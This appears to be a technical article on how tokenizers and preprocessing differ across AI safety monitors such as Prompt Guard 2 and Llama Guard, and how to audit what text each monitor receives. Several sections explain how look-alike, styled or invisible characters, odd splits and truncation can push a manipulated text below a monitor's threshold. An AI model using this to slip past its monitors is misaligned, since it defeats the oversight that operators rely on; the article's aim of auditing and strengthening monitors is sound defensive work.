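# Tokenizer differences among AI monitors: a weakness and a possible safeguard

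## How a model turns text into tokens, and what a monitor does with them

An AI monitor is a model or classifier that reads text and scores it for danger or manipulation. Companies use monitors to screen what users type to chatbots and what the chatbots answer. Other monitors check the commands and notes an AI agent writes while it works. Some systems run several monitors at once so that one might catch what another misses.

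Like all language models, these monitors compute with numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and gives the model the number of each piece. These pieces are called tokens, and each may be a word, part of a word, a character or a byte. Other steps often come first, such as cleaning up unusual characters or truncating overlong text. Everything done to a text before the model reads it is called preprocessing.

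Models preprocess text differently, so two monitors can receive the same message but work on different input. Developers rarely give this much thought. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) note in *TokSuite*, a comparison of fourteen widely used tokenizers, that many open models use an off-the-shelf tokenizer.

### Characters, code points and bytes

Unicode, the standard behind nearly all digital text, gives every character a number called a code point, usually written as "U+" followed by the number in base 16. Latin "a" is U+0061, and Cyrillic "а" is U+0430. Most fonts draw these two letters with exactly the same shape, but a computer treats them as different characters, just as it does "a" and "q". Pairs like this are called look-alike characters. Unicode also contains invisible characters, which take up a place in the stored text but normally show nothing on screen. They have ordinary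 uses. Persian spelling, for example, uses one to keep neighboring letters from joining.

Computers store code points as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. The dominant scheme is UTF-8, which 98.5% of websites used in 2025, according to a figure cited in *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025). UTF-8 uses one to four bytes per character. The 128 ASCII characters (unaccented Latin letters, digits, common punctuation) take one byte each, a Cyrillic letter takes two, a letter in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, takes three, and most emoji take four.

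### Normalization

Some characters can be written as more than one valid sequence of code points. The letter "é" can be a single code point, U+00E9, which takes two bytes. It can also be two code points, a plain "e" followed by a combining accent, U+0301, that appears over the letter before it. Together these take three bytes. The two versions look the same, but a program that compares them byte by byte will find them unequal.

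Normalization replaces equivalent spellings with one standard spelling. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), the official specification, defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent spellings represent the same character and should always look and behave alike, as the two forms of "é" do. Compatibility equivalence, which is looser, links characters that have the same core identity but may intentionally look different, such as a superscript "9" and an ordinary "9", or the wide "Ａ" of East Asian typesetting and an ordinary "A".

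The procedure first breaks every composite character into its parts, then sorts any stacked accents into a fixed order. The result is the form NFD. NFC adds a step that recombines the parts wherever a single composite code point exists. NFKD and NFKC follow the same steps as NFD and NFC, but also break up compatibility characters at the start, which turns styled characters into plain ones. The K stands for "compatibility" because C already stood for "composition".

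| Stored text | Code points | UTF-8 bytes | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| é as one code point | U+00E9 | 2 | unchanged | unchanged |
| é as "e" plus accent | U+0065, U+0301 | 3 | U+00E9 | U+00E9 |
| full-width Ａ | U+FF21 | 3 | unchanged | plain A (U+0041) |
| Cyrillic а | U+0430 | 2 | unchanged | unchanged |

Normalization merges different spellings of the same character. No normalization form merges the Latin "a" and Cyrillic "а" in the bottom row, because they are letters from different alphabets that look alike.

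NFKC might look like the safe choice for a monitor, since it removes the most variation. The Consortium warns against applying it blindly to arbitrary text, because it also erases distinctions that carry meaning: 2⁹ comes out as 29. (Which cleaning steps are worth their cost is a question of its own.)

Of the fourteen tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues examined, ten apply no Unicode normalization, two apply NFC (those of Qwen 3 and Aya), one applies NFD, and one, the tokenizer of the multilingual model XGLM, applies NFKC. Without normalization, a vocabulary can contain two separate tokens that both look like "é". Eleven of the tokenizers keep invisible characters as tokens, and one passes on their three raw bytes. The other two, those of XGLM and mBERT (the multilingual version of Google's older BERT model), convert or delete them.

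An auditor cannot safely infer any of this from the name of the software. SentencePiece, a widely used tokenizer library, applies NFKC by default (Kudo and Richardson, 2018). Yet Phi-3 and Gemma 2, which Altıntaş and colleagues list with SentencePiece-style splitting, do no normalization. SentencePiece's "NFKC" is also only a subset of the official algorithm, because it leaves out part of the sorting of stacked accents. The library saves its normalization rules inside the model file, so a copy of that file is enough to reproduce what the library does.

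Some preprocessing goes well beyond Unicode's rules. *Normalization and pre-tokenization*, part of a course by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, shows the tokenizer for the lowercase version of BERT turning "Héllò hôw are ü?" into "hello how are u?". For that model, "É", "é" and "e" are the same letter, however someone types them.

### Pre-tokenization

Most tokenizers next split the text into rough, word-like chunks, a step called pre-tokenization. No token can cross the boundary between two chunks, so a tokenizer that splits at spaces can never make "New York" a single token.

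Hugging Face runs the sentence "Hello, how are  you?", with two spaces before "you", through the tokenizers of three older models. BERT's tokenizer splits the text at spaces and punctuation and discards the spaces, which leaves six chunks and no trace of the double space. GPT-2's tokenizer splits in the same places but attaches each space to the word after it. The extra space becomes its own chunk, for a total of seven. T5's tokenizer splits only at spaces, so "Hello," and "you?" keep their punctuation and there are four chunks. It also drops the extra space.

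Tokenizers also differ in how they split numbers and contractions. GPT-4's tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits, while Qwen 3's splits them into single digits. GPT-2's always separates "we" from "'ll", but the tokenizer of BLOOM, a multilingual open model, can keep "we'll" whole if it was common enough in the text used to build its vocabulary.

### Splitting words into tokens

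Most tokenizers use one of three algorithms for the remaining steps. The algorithms differ in how they build a vocabulary and how they apply it to a new word, and a toy example with the word "unhappy" shows both differences.

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) began in 1994 as a data compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to split words. Training starts with every word in a text collection split into single characters. The program counts all adjacent pairs, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol everywhere it occurs, and counts again. Each round adds one entry to the vocabulary, and training stops after a preset number of rounds. The result is an ordered list of merges. In their example, a dictionary with "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" yields merges for "low" and for a word-final "er", so "lower",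 which is not in the dictionary, becomes low|er.

To split a new word, BPE spells it out and replays the merges in the order of the list. Suppose training produced these five: u+n, un+h, a+p, ap+p, app+y. Then "unhappy" goes through these states:

- u|n|h|a|p|p|y
- un|h|a|p|p|y
- unh|a|p|p|y
- unh|ap|p|y
- unh|app|y
- unh|appy

The result is two meaningless tokens. Adding a later merge h+appy would not help, because the "h" would already be part of "unh".

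WordPiece, which BERT uses, also builds its vocabulary by merging, but it favors pairs whose parts rarely appear separately. It splits new words quite differently. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes the method as longest match first. WordPiece takes the longest vocabulary entry that fits the beginning of the word, then the longest that fits the beginning of what remains, and so on. Pieces from inside a word carry the prefix "##", so "johanson" may become johan|##son. If the vocabulary contains "un", "unh", "##happy" and "##appy", WordPiece splits "unhappy" into unh|##appy, because "unh" is longer than "un".

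The method never revises an earlier choice. Without "##appy" in that vocabulary, it would fail on "unhappy", even though un|##happy would have worked, and WordPiece would replace the entire word with a single "unknown" token. Real vocabularies include single letters as pieces, which protects ordinary English words from this failure but gives unusual strings less protection. BERT's tokenizer also replaces any word of more than 100 characters with one unknown token, a rule that *Delta Tokenizer* (2026) describes because it interferes with processing long texts in parallel.

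Unigram, the method that Kudo (2018) introduced in *Subword Regularization*, works in the opposite direction. It starts from a vocabulary far larger than needed and estimates a probability for each piece. It then works out how much worse the vocabulary would fit the training text without that piece, and discards the least useful, perhaps a fifth of them, before repeating the process until the vocabulary is small enough. Single characters always stay. To split a new word, Unigram treats the pieces as independent, so the probability of a split into pieces x₁ to x_M is the product

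P(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_M),

and it picks the split with the highest value. Let P(un) = 0.1, P(happy) = 0.05, P(unh) = 0.02 and P(appy) = 0.01. Then un|happy has probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and unh|appy has 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. Unigram prefers un|happy by a factor of 25.

So a BPE model and a Unigram model can receive the same seven ordinary letters, and only the Unigram model gets a token for "happy". Two BPE models can also split text differently, because a BPE vocabulary depends on the text it was trained on. Sennrich and colleagues warn that two BPE vocabularies trained separately may split the same name differently.

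The tokens also depend on where the text begins and ends. If a system reads a long document in blocks and one block ends after "un", the toy BPE list splits the next block's "happy" into h|appy. The result is un|h|appy, whereas tokenizing the whole document in one pass gives unh|appy. Firestone and colleagues prove that tokenizing two strings separately and joining the results does not always give the tokens of the joined string. Overlapping the blocks prevents most of these differences. *Delta Tokenizer* reports that the tokens from one method of joining overlapping blocks differed from those of a single pass in only 25 of 60,000 random trials with six tokenizers.

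### Characters the vocabulary lacks

No vocabulary has room for every character in Unicode, and this is where tokenizers differ most in their handling of unusual text.

The older solution is to replace text the vocabulary does not cover with an unknown token. Two different words that each contain an uncovered character both turn into the same token, and the model cannot recover the difference later. In WordPiece, a single such character turns the whole word into the unknown token. T5's tokenizer cannot represent curly braces, which made T5 a poor fit for many programming languages. TokenMonster, an unusual English-only tokenizer in the *TokSuite* comparison, skips text it does not cover.

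The newer solution is to make bytes part of the vocabulary. There are only 256 possible byte values and every text consists of them, so no text contains unknown symbols. A byte-level tokenizer runs BPE on bytes from the start. Common words still end up as single tokens, but a token can end in the middle of a character. Firestone and colleagues show an OpenAI vocabulary splitting the Devanagari letter "अ" into a two-byte token and a one-byte token, neither of which is a character by itself. GPT-2 introduced byte-level BPE. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) describes current production tokenizers, including those of OpenAI, Llama 3 and Mistral, as variants of it that differ mainly in pre-tokenization, vocabulary size and training text.

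Byte fallback is more conservative, because its merges work on whole characters and it uses the 256 byte tokens only for characters that have no token. Llama 1 and 2, the early Mistral models and Gemma 1 to 3 all use it. Firestone and colleagues give the example of an Old Church Slavonic word containing a many-eyed "o", a letter that occurs in one fifteenth-century manuscript. Gemma 3's tokenizer produces three byte tokens for that letter and ordinary tokens for the rest of the word. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) points out that merges do not combine with fallback bytes. The tokenizer therefore splits the text on either side of such a letter separately. This preserves the word's spelling in an unfamiliar sequence of tokens, whereas replacing the word with an unknown token would have lost it.

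ByT5, a Google model, drops learned pieces altogether and reads raw bytes. Its vocabulary has 259 entries.

Tokenizers can differ even when they all have bytes available. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran the same public texts through the byte-level BPE tokenizers of three current Chinese models and counted how many tokens were fragments of non-ASCII characters.

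| Language | Qwen3.8 | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.003% | 0.004% | 0.033% |
| Thai | 0.063% | 13.4% | 0.29% |
| Hebrew | 0.22% | 12.3% | 43.9% |
| Armenian | 9.8% | 81.5% | 90.7% |

The three are nearly the same on Russian. On Hebrew, such fragments make up more than 40% of MiniCPM5's tokens but only about 0.2% of Qwen3.8's. Someone who chose these three as monitors for their different tokenizers would get substantial differences on some languages and very small ones on others.

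### Numbers and vectors

Each token has a number that identifies a row in the model's embedding table. The row is a vector, a list of values learned in training, which the network uses in its calculations. In Qwen3.8-27B, the table has 248,320 rows of 5,120 values each. The token numbers are only labels, so they can differ between models. The single-byte tokens have numbers 0 to 255 in Qwen's vocabulary and 22 to 277 in MiniCPM5's.

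Token numbers are arbitrary labels, so the numbers for two splits of the same text need not resemble each other. Kudo lists five ways to split "Hello World" with a single vocabulary. Hell|o|world gives 13586, 137, 255, and H|ello|world gives 320, 7363, 255. Kudo notes that a translation model treats these as completely different inputs. Normally a model receives only the split that its own tokenizer produces, which is the standard tokenization (papers call it canonical). Retokenization means splitting the same text into other valid tokens without changing any characters.

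How well a model handles an unusual token depends partly on how often that token appeared in training. Zhang and colleagues found that most byte tokens had been trained substantially. They measured the length of token vectors in four open models, a rough sign of how much training has changed each vector. Only the vectors for the 13 bytes that never occur in valid UTF-8 were still at their starting values. All the other non-ASCII bytes looked like frequently used tokens. The difficulty with byte tokens probably arises instead because many characters share each byte, so the model has to work out each character from a sequence of bytes.

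The number of tokens also matters because models accept a limited number at a time, and some systems cut off the rest. Altıntaş and colleagues measured 1.15 tokens per English word for mBERT's tokenizer and 4.40 for ByT5's, which is byte-level. With a limit of 512 tokens, a model would get through about 445 words using mBERT's tokenizer and about 116 using ByT5's. If the text is cut off there, a model using ByT5's tokenizer would not receive a troubling sentence that starts at word 200.

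### From tokens to an alarm

A monitor runs these vectors through its network and produces a score, typically between 0 and 1, where higher means more suspicious. Some monitors are small classifiers trained on labeled examples, and others are general-purpose language models instructed to rate the text. In both cases, the operator chooses a threshold, and the monitor flags any text whose score reaches it.

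Two rates describe how well this works. The detection rate is the share of dangerous texts that the monitor flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of ordinary texts that it flags. Suppose a test set has three dangerous texts with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four ordinary ones with scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags two of the three dangerous texts and one of the four ordinary ones, so the detection rate is 67% and the false alarm rate is 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false alarm without changing the detection rate. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all three dangerous texts but keeps the false alarm.

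Since both rates change with the threshold, researchers often report a measure that does not depend on it, the AUROC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic". That characteristic is the curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate as the threshold varies. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous text scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting half. The test set above has twelve such pairs. The dangerous text scores higher in all but one of them, where it scores 0.4 and the ordinary text scores 0.6, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

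A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless, because AUROC averages over thresholds that no operator would choose. Dangerous texts are rare. If a service handles a million messages a day and 100 of them are dangerous, a monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate will flag 90 dangerous messages and about 10,000 harmless ones. Such a service needs to know the detection rate at a very low false alarm rate, which can't be determined from the AUROC alone.

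An unusual character changes a text's bytes and possibly its tokens, and through the tokens' vectors it can change the score. A text that would have scored 0.7 may now score 0.4 and pass under a threshold of 0.5, although it looks the same to a person. A tokenizer that applies NFKC turns a full-width "Ａ" into a plain one before splitting the text, so its monitor gives the altered text the same score as the original. A monitor without that step may give it a much lower score. Firestone and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the problem when they write that all tokenizers will split look-alike strings differently because the underlying code points differ.

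A difference in tokenizers can therefore hide a manipulated text from one monitor and expose it to another, and a wide gap between the two monitors' scores may be a sign that someone has tampered with the text. It is less clear whether a system's builder can rely on this. Monitors with different names may share a tokenizer. For example, Phi-3 reuses Llama 2's vocabulary, and Phi-4 uses one of OpenAI's. Monitors with different tokenizers nearly always differ in training data, size and architecture too, and any of these could be the reason one catches a text that another misses. The practical questions are therefore when a difference in tokenizers helps the defender more than it helps the attacker, and how much of that help comes from the tokenizer.

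## Tracing one text through every reader in the system

To make sense of two monitors' scores, an auditor needs to know what text reached each monitor, the model they watch, and the person who reviews flagged messages. The most direct way to find out is to send a harmless test text through the whole system and save a copy after every step that might change it.

The example text is "Ｎew  café menu", with a full-width N, two spaces after "New", and an "é" made of a plain "e" and a combining accent. It has 15 code points. The table shows what four readers might receive, with a dot for each space.

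| Reader | Text after cleaning | Code points |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer, on a web page | Ｎew·café·menu | not visible |
| Monitored model, byte-level BPE without normalization | Ｎew··café·menu | 15 |
| Monitor with the lowercase BERT tokenizer | ｎew, cafe, menu | 11 |
| Monitor with the Prompt Guard 2 tokenizer | Newcafémenu | 11 |

The reviewer sees a single space after "New" because web pages normally collapse repeated spaces. BERT's tokenizer lowercases the text and removes accents and spaces as usual, but leaves the "n" full-width. Prompt Guard 2 is a small Meta classifier built to detect attempts to manipulate a chatbot. *Tokenization Confusion* (Chester, 2025) found that Prompt Guard 2's tokenizer file applies NFKC and deletes spaces, so "hi there this is a test" becomes "hitherethisisatest".

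The two monitors end up with different letters but the same number of code points. A log of lengths alone would not show the difference, so the audit should save the code points themselves.

### Arrival and decoding

Some readers never receive the text. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2* notes that the classifier is designed to screen only prompts, not a model's responses. The log should therefore begin by listing the readers that received each message. It should also keep the raw bytes, or at least a hash of them, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any byte does.

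Decoding turns those bytes into characters, and it produces incorrect ones when a program assumes the wrong scheme. For example, the two UTF-8 bytes of a single-code-point "é" become "Ã©" under Windows-1252, an older scheme. Other programs escape special characters, writing out each character's code in visible letters and digits. At this step the log should record the scheme the program assumed and the resulting code points.

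### Which invisible characters survive

Programs often delete control characters and other invisible characters, but not always the same ones. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) looked for invisible characters that survive ordinary handling. They wanted to use them to hide marks in documents, so that authors could later show that someone had trained a model on their text. They started with 235 code points from Unicode's "Control" and "Format" categories, dropped those that showed on screen or changed the layout, and followed 130 through websites, PDFs, chatbots, tokenizers and the pipelines that clean training data.

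| Path | Characters preserved, of 130 |
|---|---|
| Copying from LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia or GitHub | 130 |
| Extracting text from a PDF with a script | 20 |
| Copying from a PDF in Chrome | 19 |
| Copying from a PDF in Acrobat Reader | 6 |
| Copying from a PDF in Firefox | 0 |
| Typing into DeepSeek or Le Chat | 130 |
| Typing into ChatGPT | 32 |
| Cleaning with the pipeline of the Pile, a training dataset | 123 |
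| Cleaning with five other training-data pipelines | 130 |

The PDF results depend on the font as well as the viewer. The script recovered 20 invisible characters from a file in DejaVu Sans but only 2 from one in Helvetica. These differences can prevent a reviewer from reproducing an alarm. If they copy the flagged PDF's text from Firefox into the monitor, they submit a clean version, although the system's extraction script may have passed on 20 invisible characters.

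On the web, the result depends on where a program gets the text. Copying from a Reddit page returned all 130 characters, but the page's source code escaped all of them. LinkedIn's source escaped 105. A monitor that scans the source and a model that receives the copied text would therefore work on different strings. Similarly, Le Chat repeated all 130 characters when they were typed in, but returned escape codes when the same text was uploaded as a file.

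The chatbot figures come from asking each chatbot to repeat a text with the invisible character between "A" and "B". Li and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's interface filters most of the characters. Their test could not show whether this happened before or after the text reached the model. An auditor with access to the system can find out by logging the text as it enters and leaves the model. The log should list each character that a step removed or escaped, and its position. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) found that models from two providers read invisible characters differently, and suggests tokenizers and training data as explanations but does not test them.

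Li and colleagues also ran the characters through ten tokenizers. Nine produced at least one token for every character, while T5-small's ignored six and added exactly one token for each of the other 124. GPT-4o's tokenizer added between one and four tokens per character, and four for 64 of them. T5-small's tokenizer has no byte tokens, so many of its single tokens are likely to be the unknown token, and its low count probably isn't a sign of better handling. An auditor should check which tokens came out as well as how many.

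### Normalization and truncation

A record of normalization needs the text from before and after the step, plus a hash of the tokenizer file, since that file may contain the normalization rules. The order of the steps also affects the result. If a program cuts the café text to nine code points and then applies NFC, the result ends in "cafe", because the accent was the tenth code point. Applying NFC before the cut produces text ending in "café".

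Carelessly truncating a text can do far more damage, as happened in Leong (2026), *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. The study tests whether statistical alarms can detect changes in the traffic reaching a safety classifier. Its test harness, which feeds texts to the classifiers, kept only the first 1,000 characters of each one.

One test used 22 harmful requests with altered endings that had led a classifier built on DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, to score them as safe. Four of the texts were between 1,304 and 1,910 characters long, so the cut removed their altered endings. The classifier gave these four scores of 0.75 to 1.00, as it should for harmful requests, and gave the other 18 about 0.01. The mean was 0.18, compared with 0.006 when all the endings were intact. Anyone who saw only the mean might have thought the classifier partly resisted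 the alterations, when it had never received four of them.

Another set contained 300 texts of more than 2,000 characters, each with a harmful passage at the beginning, in the middle or at the end of harmless filler. After the cut, the 200 texts with the passage in the middle or at the end contained only filler, and 18 of the 100 passages at the beginning were incomplete. The alarms still went off, on average after 25 to 47 of these texts, depending on the classifier. Leong points out that the alarms were detecting the filler, even though the result looked like successful detection.

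Logging each text's length before and after the cut would have exposed both problems. The log should also include the unit of the limit (characters, bytes or tokens) and which end of the text the program removes. Keeping the test texts helps too. Leong no longer had the texts from an earlier run of the 22-request test, so could not check whether the same thing had happened there.

Prompt Guard 2 is limited to 512 tokens. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. The log then needs to record where each segment starts and ends, because a sentence that crosses a boundary reaches the classifier in two parts.

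### Chat markers and token numbers

Chat models use reserved tokens to mark where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. Each reserved token has its own number in the vocabulary, and ordinary text is not supposed to produce it. But a programmer might paste a chat template into a message and ask for help with it. Depending on their settings, some tokenizers will turn the pasted marker into the reserved token, and others will split it into ordinary tokens. Code that cleans the text may delete the marker. The auditor should record whether any reserved token numbers appear in the user's part of the input.

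Markers also affect the text next to them. Many programs tokenize a message by itself and then add the template, which misses merges where the two meet. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing how well language models withstand attacks, corrects this along with errors in spacing and end-of-turn markers. With the same data and attack methods, the corrections raised the measured success rate of attacks on some models by up to 28%. An auditor should therefore log the tokens of the complete input, including the template.

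The log needs token numbers because the text alone does not show how a tokenizer split it. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that the number of possible splits grows exponentially with the text's length. If a program decodes a model's tokens and passes the text to a monitor with the same tokenizer, the monitor receives the standard tokenization, even if the model produced a different one.

Token numbers also show how much a small change to a text affects each reader. In an example from *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Gemma 2's tokenizer turns "This is a string, or is it?" into 10 tokens, including a start marker. Changing the capitalization of some letters raises the count to 14, and the two lists have only five numbers in common. A monitor with the lowercase BERT tokenizer would receive identical tokens for both versions.

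### Prompt Guard 2 and the tokenizer families

*PromptGuard 2* reports that Meta added a "tokenization fix" to the new version of its monitor to counter adversarial tokenization, in which text is altered so that it splits into misleading tokens. It gives no further details, but the deletion of spaces that Chester found in the tokenizer file fits this description well. With spaces deleted, "t e a" and "tea" give the classifier the same input, so stray spaces inside a word no longer change its tokens. However, "now here", "no where" and "nowhere" also become the same input, and the tokenizer has to infer where words begin and end.

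Similar cleaning can happen outside the tokenizer. DragonHPC's page *dragon.ai.inference.prompt guard utils.PromptGuard* documents a wrapper, code that other programs use to call Prompt Guard, which has its own function for removing spaces that break up larger tokens. Two companies can therefore run a classifier of the same name and give it different text from the same input, so an auditor has to check the calling code as well as the tokenizer file.

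Prompt Guard 2 uses a Unigram tokenizer. In a 2025 test of nine classifiers, one kind of altered text affected those with BPE and WordPiece tokenizers but not those with Unigram. However, Chester found altered prompts that Prompt Guard 2 scored as safe, so no tokenizer family is immune.

The nine-classifier result also doesn't prove that the tokenizer made the difference, because models from different tokenizer families tend to differ in architecture and training too. Separating these causes requires models that differ only in their tokenizers, which Altıntaş and colleagues trained for this purpose. Until these causes are separated, it is reasonable to test a BPE monitor and a Unigram monitor together, but the builder can't assume that one will catch what the other misses.

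### Separate or shared input

The audit also bears on a design choice: should a monitor prepare the text itself, or read what the monitored model reads?

Prompt Guard 2 is a separate monitor that takes a plain string and applies its own tokenizer, so it can work alongside any model, including one that a company can access only over the internet. Its errors may also differ from the model's. But the text it receives and the text the model receives can start to differ at each step in the audit, and its score applies only to the text it received.

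A monitor with shared input either starts from the model's own token numbers or is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the values the network computes as it processes those tokens. This removes the mismatch, because there is only one version of the text, but it requires access to the model's internals. The monitor also has the same blind spots as the model. If the tokenizer turns two different characters into the same unknown token, the monitor can't tell them apart either.

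A character that the model's tokenizer deletes cannot influence the model, so its loss may not matter while only the model uses the text. It can matter when an AI agent forwards the original file to another program, which may read the missing character. Also, if an unusual split leads the model to misinterpret a passage, its activations will reflect the misinterpretation, and a classifier that relies on them may make the same mistake.

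Some monitors are separate models that share a tokenizer with the model they monitor. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes one such monitor, Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters and the same tokenizer as Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, two of the models it was designed for. It still places the text in its own prompt and tokenizes it again, so truncation or templates can differ. Meta also offers Llama Guard 4 for use with Llama 3 models, which have a different tokenizer, so whether the tokenizers match has to be checked for each system.

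A builder who can log the model's tokens can get some of the benefit of both designs by running a separate monitor twice, once on the original string and once on the text decoded from the model's token numbers. If the monitor normally gives the same score to the same text, a gap between the two scores must come from cleaning, normalization or truncation on the model's side. The comparison won't reveal an unusual split, because the monitor tokenizes both strings afresh. To find one, the auditor has to compare the model's token numbers with those the model's tokenizer normally produces for the same text.

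## Measuring how differently models react to unusual characters

Logs record what text each monitor received, but not how much a difference in the text affects the score. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models that are identical apart from their tokenizers, so comparing them can help measure how much the tokenizer contributes to that effect. If the models react differently to an altered text, the cause is either the tokenizer or chance.

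Comparing the reactions of models that share a tokenizer also shows how much variation other causes, such as size and training data, can produce on their own. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine detectors of AI-written text, several of which share a tokenizer.

### Fourteen models and 4,941 questions

All fourteen models follow the design of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters, not counting the vectors for individual tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues trained each one on about 100 billion tokens from the same documents in the same order. English made up 40 billion of the tokens, and Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Persian made up 15 billion each.

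Training begins from random values, and different starting values can lead to different models. The fourteen networks could share most of their starting values, but each embedding table has its own set of rows. The researchers therefore merged all the vocabularies into one list, gave every entry a random vector, and copied the rows each model needed into that model. If two vocabularies contained "doctor", the two models started with the same vector for it.

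The test starts from 40 easy questions, such as "The capital of France is", each with several possible endings. Native speakers translated them into the other four languages and altered them in ways that occur in real text, including typos, missing accents, look-alike characters, invisible characters and styled letters. The full test, including smaller sets on arithmetic and science, has 4,941 items. The questions had to be easy because the effect of an alteration can't be measured if the model already fails on the plain version.

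The test computes the probability the model gives each ending and adjusts it for the ending's length in bytes. The ending with the highest result counts as the model's answer, so the model doesn't have to write one out. Adjusting by tokens would have made the result depend on how finely each tokenizer splits the text.

The measure is the relative accuracy drop:

drop = (accuracy on plain questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on plain questions

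For example, the model with GPT-2's tokenizer gets 95% of the plain English questions right. With full-width letters, its accuracy falls to about 39%, so the drop is (0.95 − 0.39) / 0.95, or 0.59. Random guessing among four endings would give 25%, a drop of 0.74. A negative drop means the model did better on the altered questions.

| Tokenizer | Average, all alterations | Styled characters, English | Look-alikes, English | Invisible characters, Persian | Invisible characters, Chinese |
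|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.18 | −0.06 |
| XGLM | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| BLOOM | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| ByT5 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.32 | −0.11 |
| Comma | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.32 | −0.07 |
| mBERT | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| GPT-2 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Phi-3 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.21 | −0.06 |
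| Gemma 2 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Aya | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Tekken (Mistral) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.24 | −0.01 |

TokenMonster has the smallest average drop, although its vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens and comes from English text alone. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that its consistency is the reason. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space before it, while TokenMonster treats them as one.

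However, the TokenMonster model was the least accurate on plain questions, scoring 76% against a mean of 84%. Multiplying plain accuracy by one minus the drop gives a rough estimate of accuracy on altered text. This estimate is about 63% for TokenMonster and 65% for Qwen 3, which has a larger drop but starts from 88%. Similarly, a monitor whose scores hardly change under alteration may still catch fewer dangerous texts than one whose scores change more.

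The other thirteen averages lie between 0.22 and 0.27. To see how much of this range could be chance, the researchers retrained the Llama 3.2 model twice, with different random starting values. The three runs had average drops of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. Two models with the same tokenizer can therefore differ by 0.03, so most of the differences in the table's first column are too small to tell us much about the ranking.

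### Normalization and the splitting method

The clearest difference is in the column for styled characters, where the mean drop is 0.53 and XGLM's is 0.11. XGLM's tokenizer applies NFKC, so its model received plain letters.

A more detailed breakdown separates the effect of normalization from that of the splitting method. It covers six kinds of styling that NFKC reverses, including full-width, double-struck and circled letters. XGLM, which uses NFKC, has a mean drop of 0.09 on these, while the other thirteen tokenizers range from 0.58 to 0.67. Those thirteen include BPE, WordPiece, raw bytes and TokenMonster's own method, so changing the splitting method moved the result by less than 0.1, while NFKC moved it by about 0.5. Milder forms of normalization made no visible difference. Qwen 3 and Aya, which use NFC, both dropped by 0.63, and TokenMonster, which uses NFD, dropped by 0.60.

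XGLM is also the only tokenizer in the set that clearly uses Unigram, which might be the real reason for its result. (Gemma 2's technical report describes its tokenizer as Unigram, but the published version uses BPE.) Results on other alterations make this unlikely. Altıntaş and colleagues tested changes that NFKC does not reverse, such as upside-down letters, added accents and hyphens between letters. XGLM had the largest drop on these, 0.53, compared with 0.40 to 0.49 for the others. Its good overall average also depends on the styled characters. Without them, the average would be 0.23, slightly worse than the mean of 0.21 for all fourteen.

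This matters when choosing monitors because NFKC is a separate step that a builder can add before any tokenizer. Two monitors may give very different results on styled text only because one of them normalizes it. That difference can serve as a warning, but it largely disappears once the builder applies NFKC to both inputs.

### Look-alikes, invisible characters and a misplaced space

Look-alike characters had a smaller effect, with a mean drop of 0.11, but the drop varied more between tokenizers relative to the mean, from 0.03 for Phi-3 and XGLM to 0.28 for Aya. Normalization can't explain these differences, since it leaves look-alikes unchanged. Aya's drop is more than twice Qwen 3's, even though both use BPE with NFC. However, each figure comes from only a few dozen questions. With 40 questions, one more mistake adds almost 0.03 to the drop, which is about the entire drop for Phi-3 and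 XGLM.

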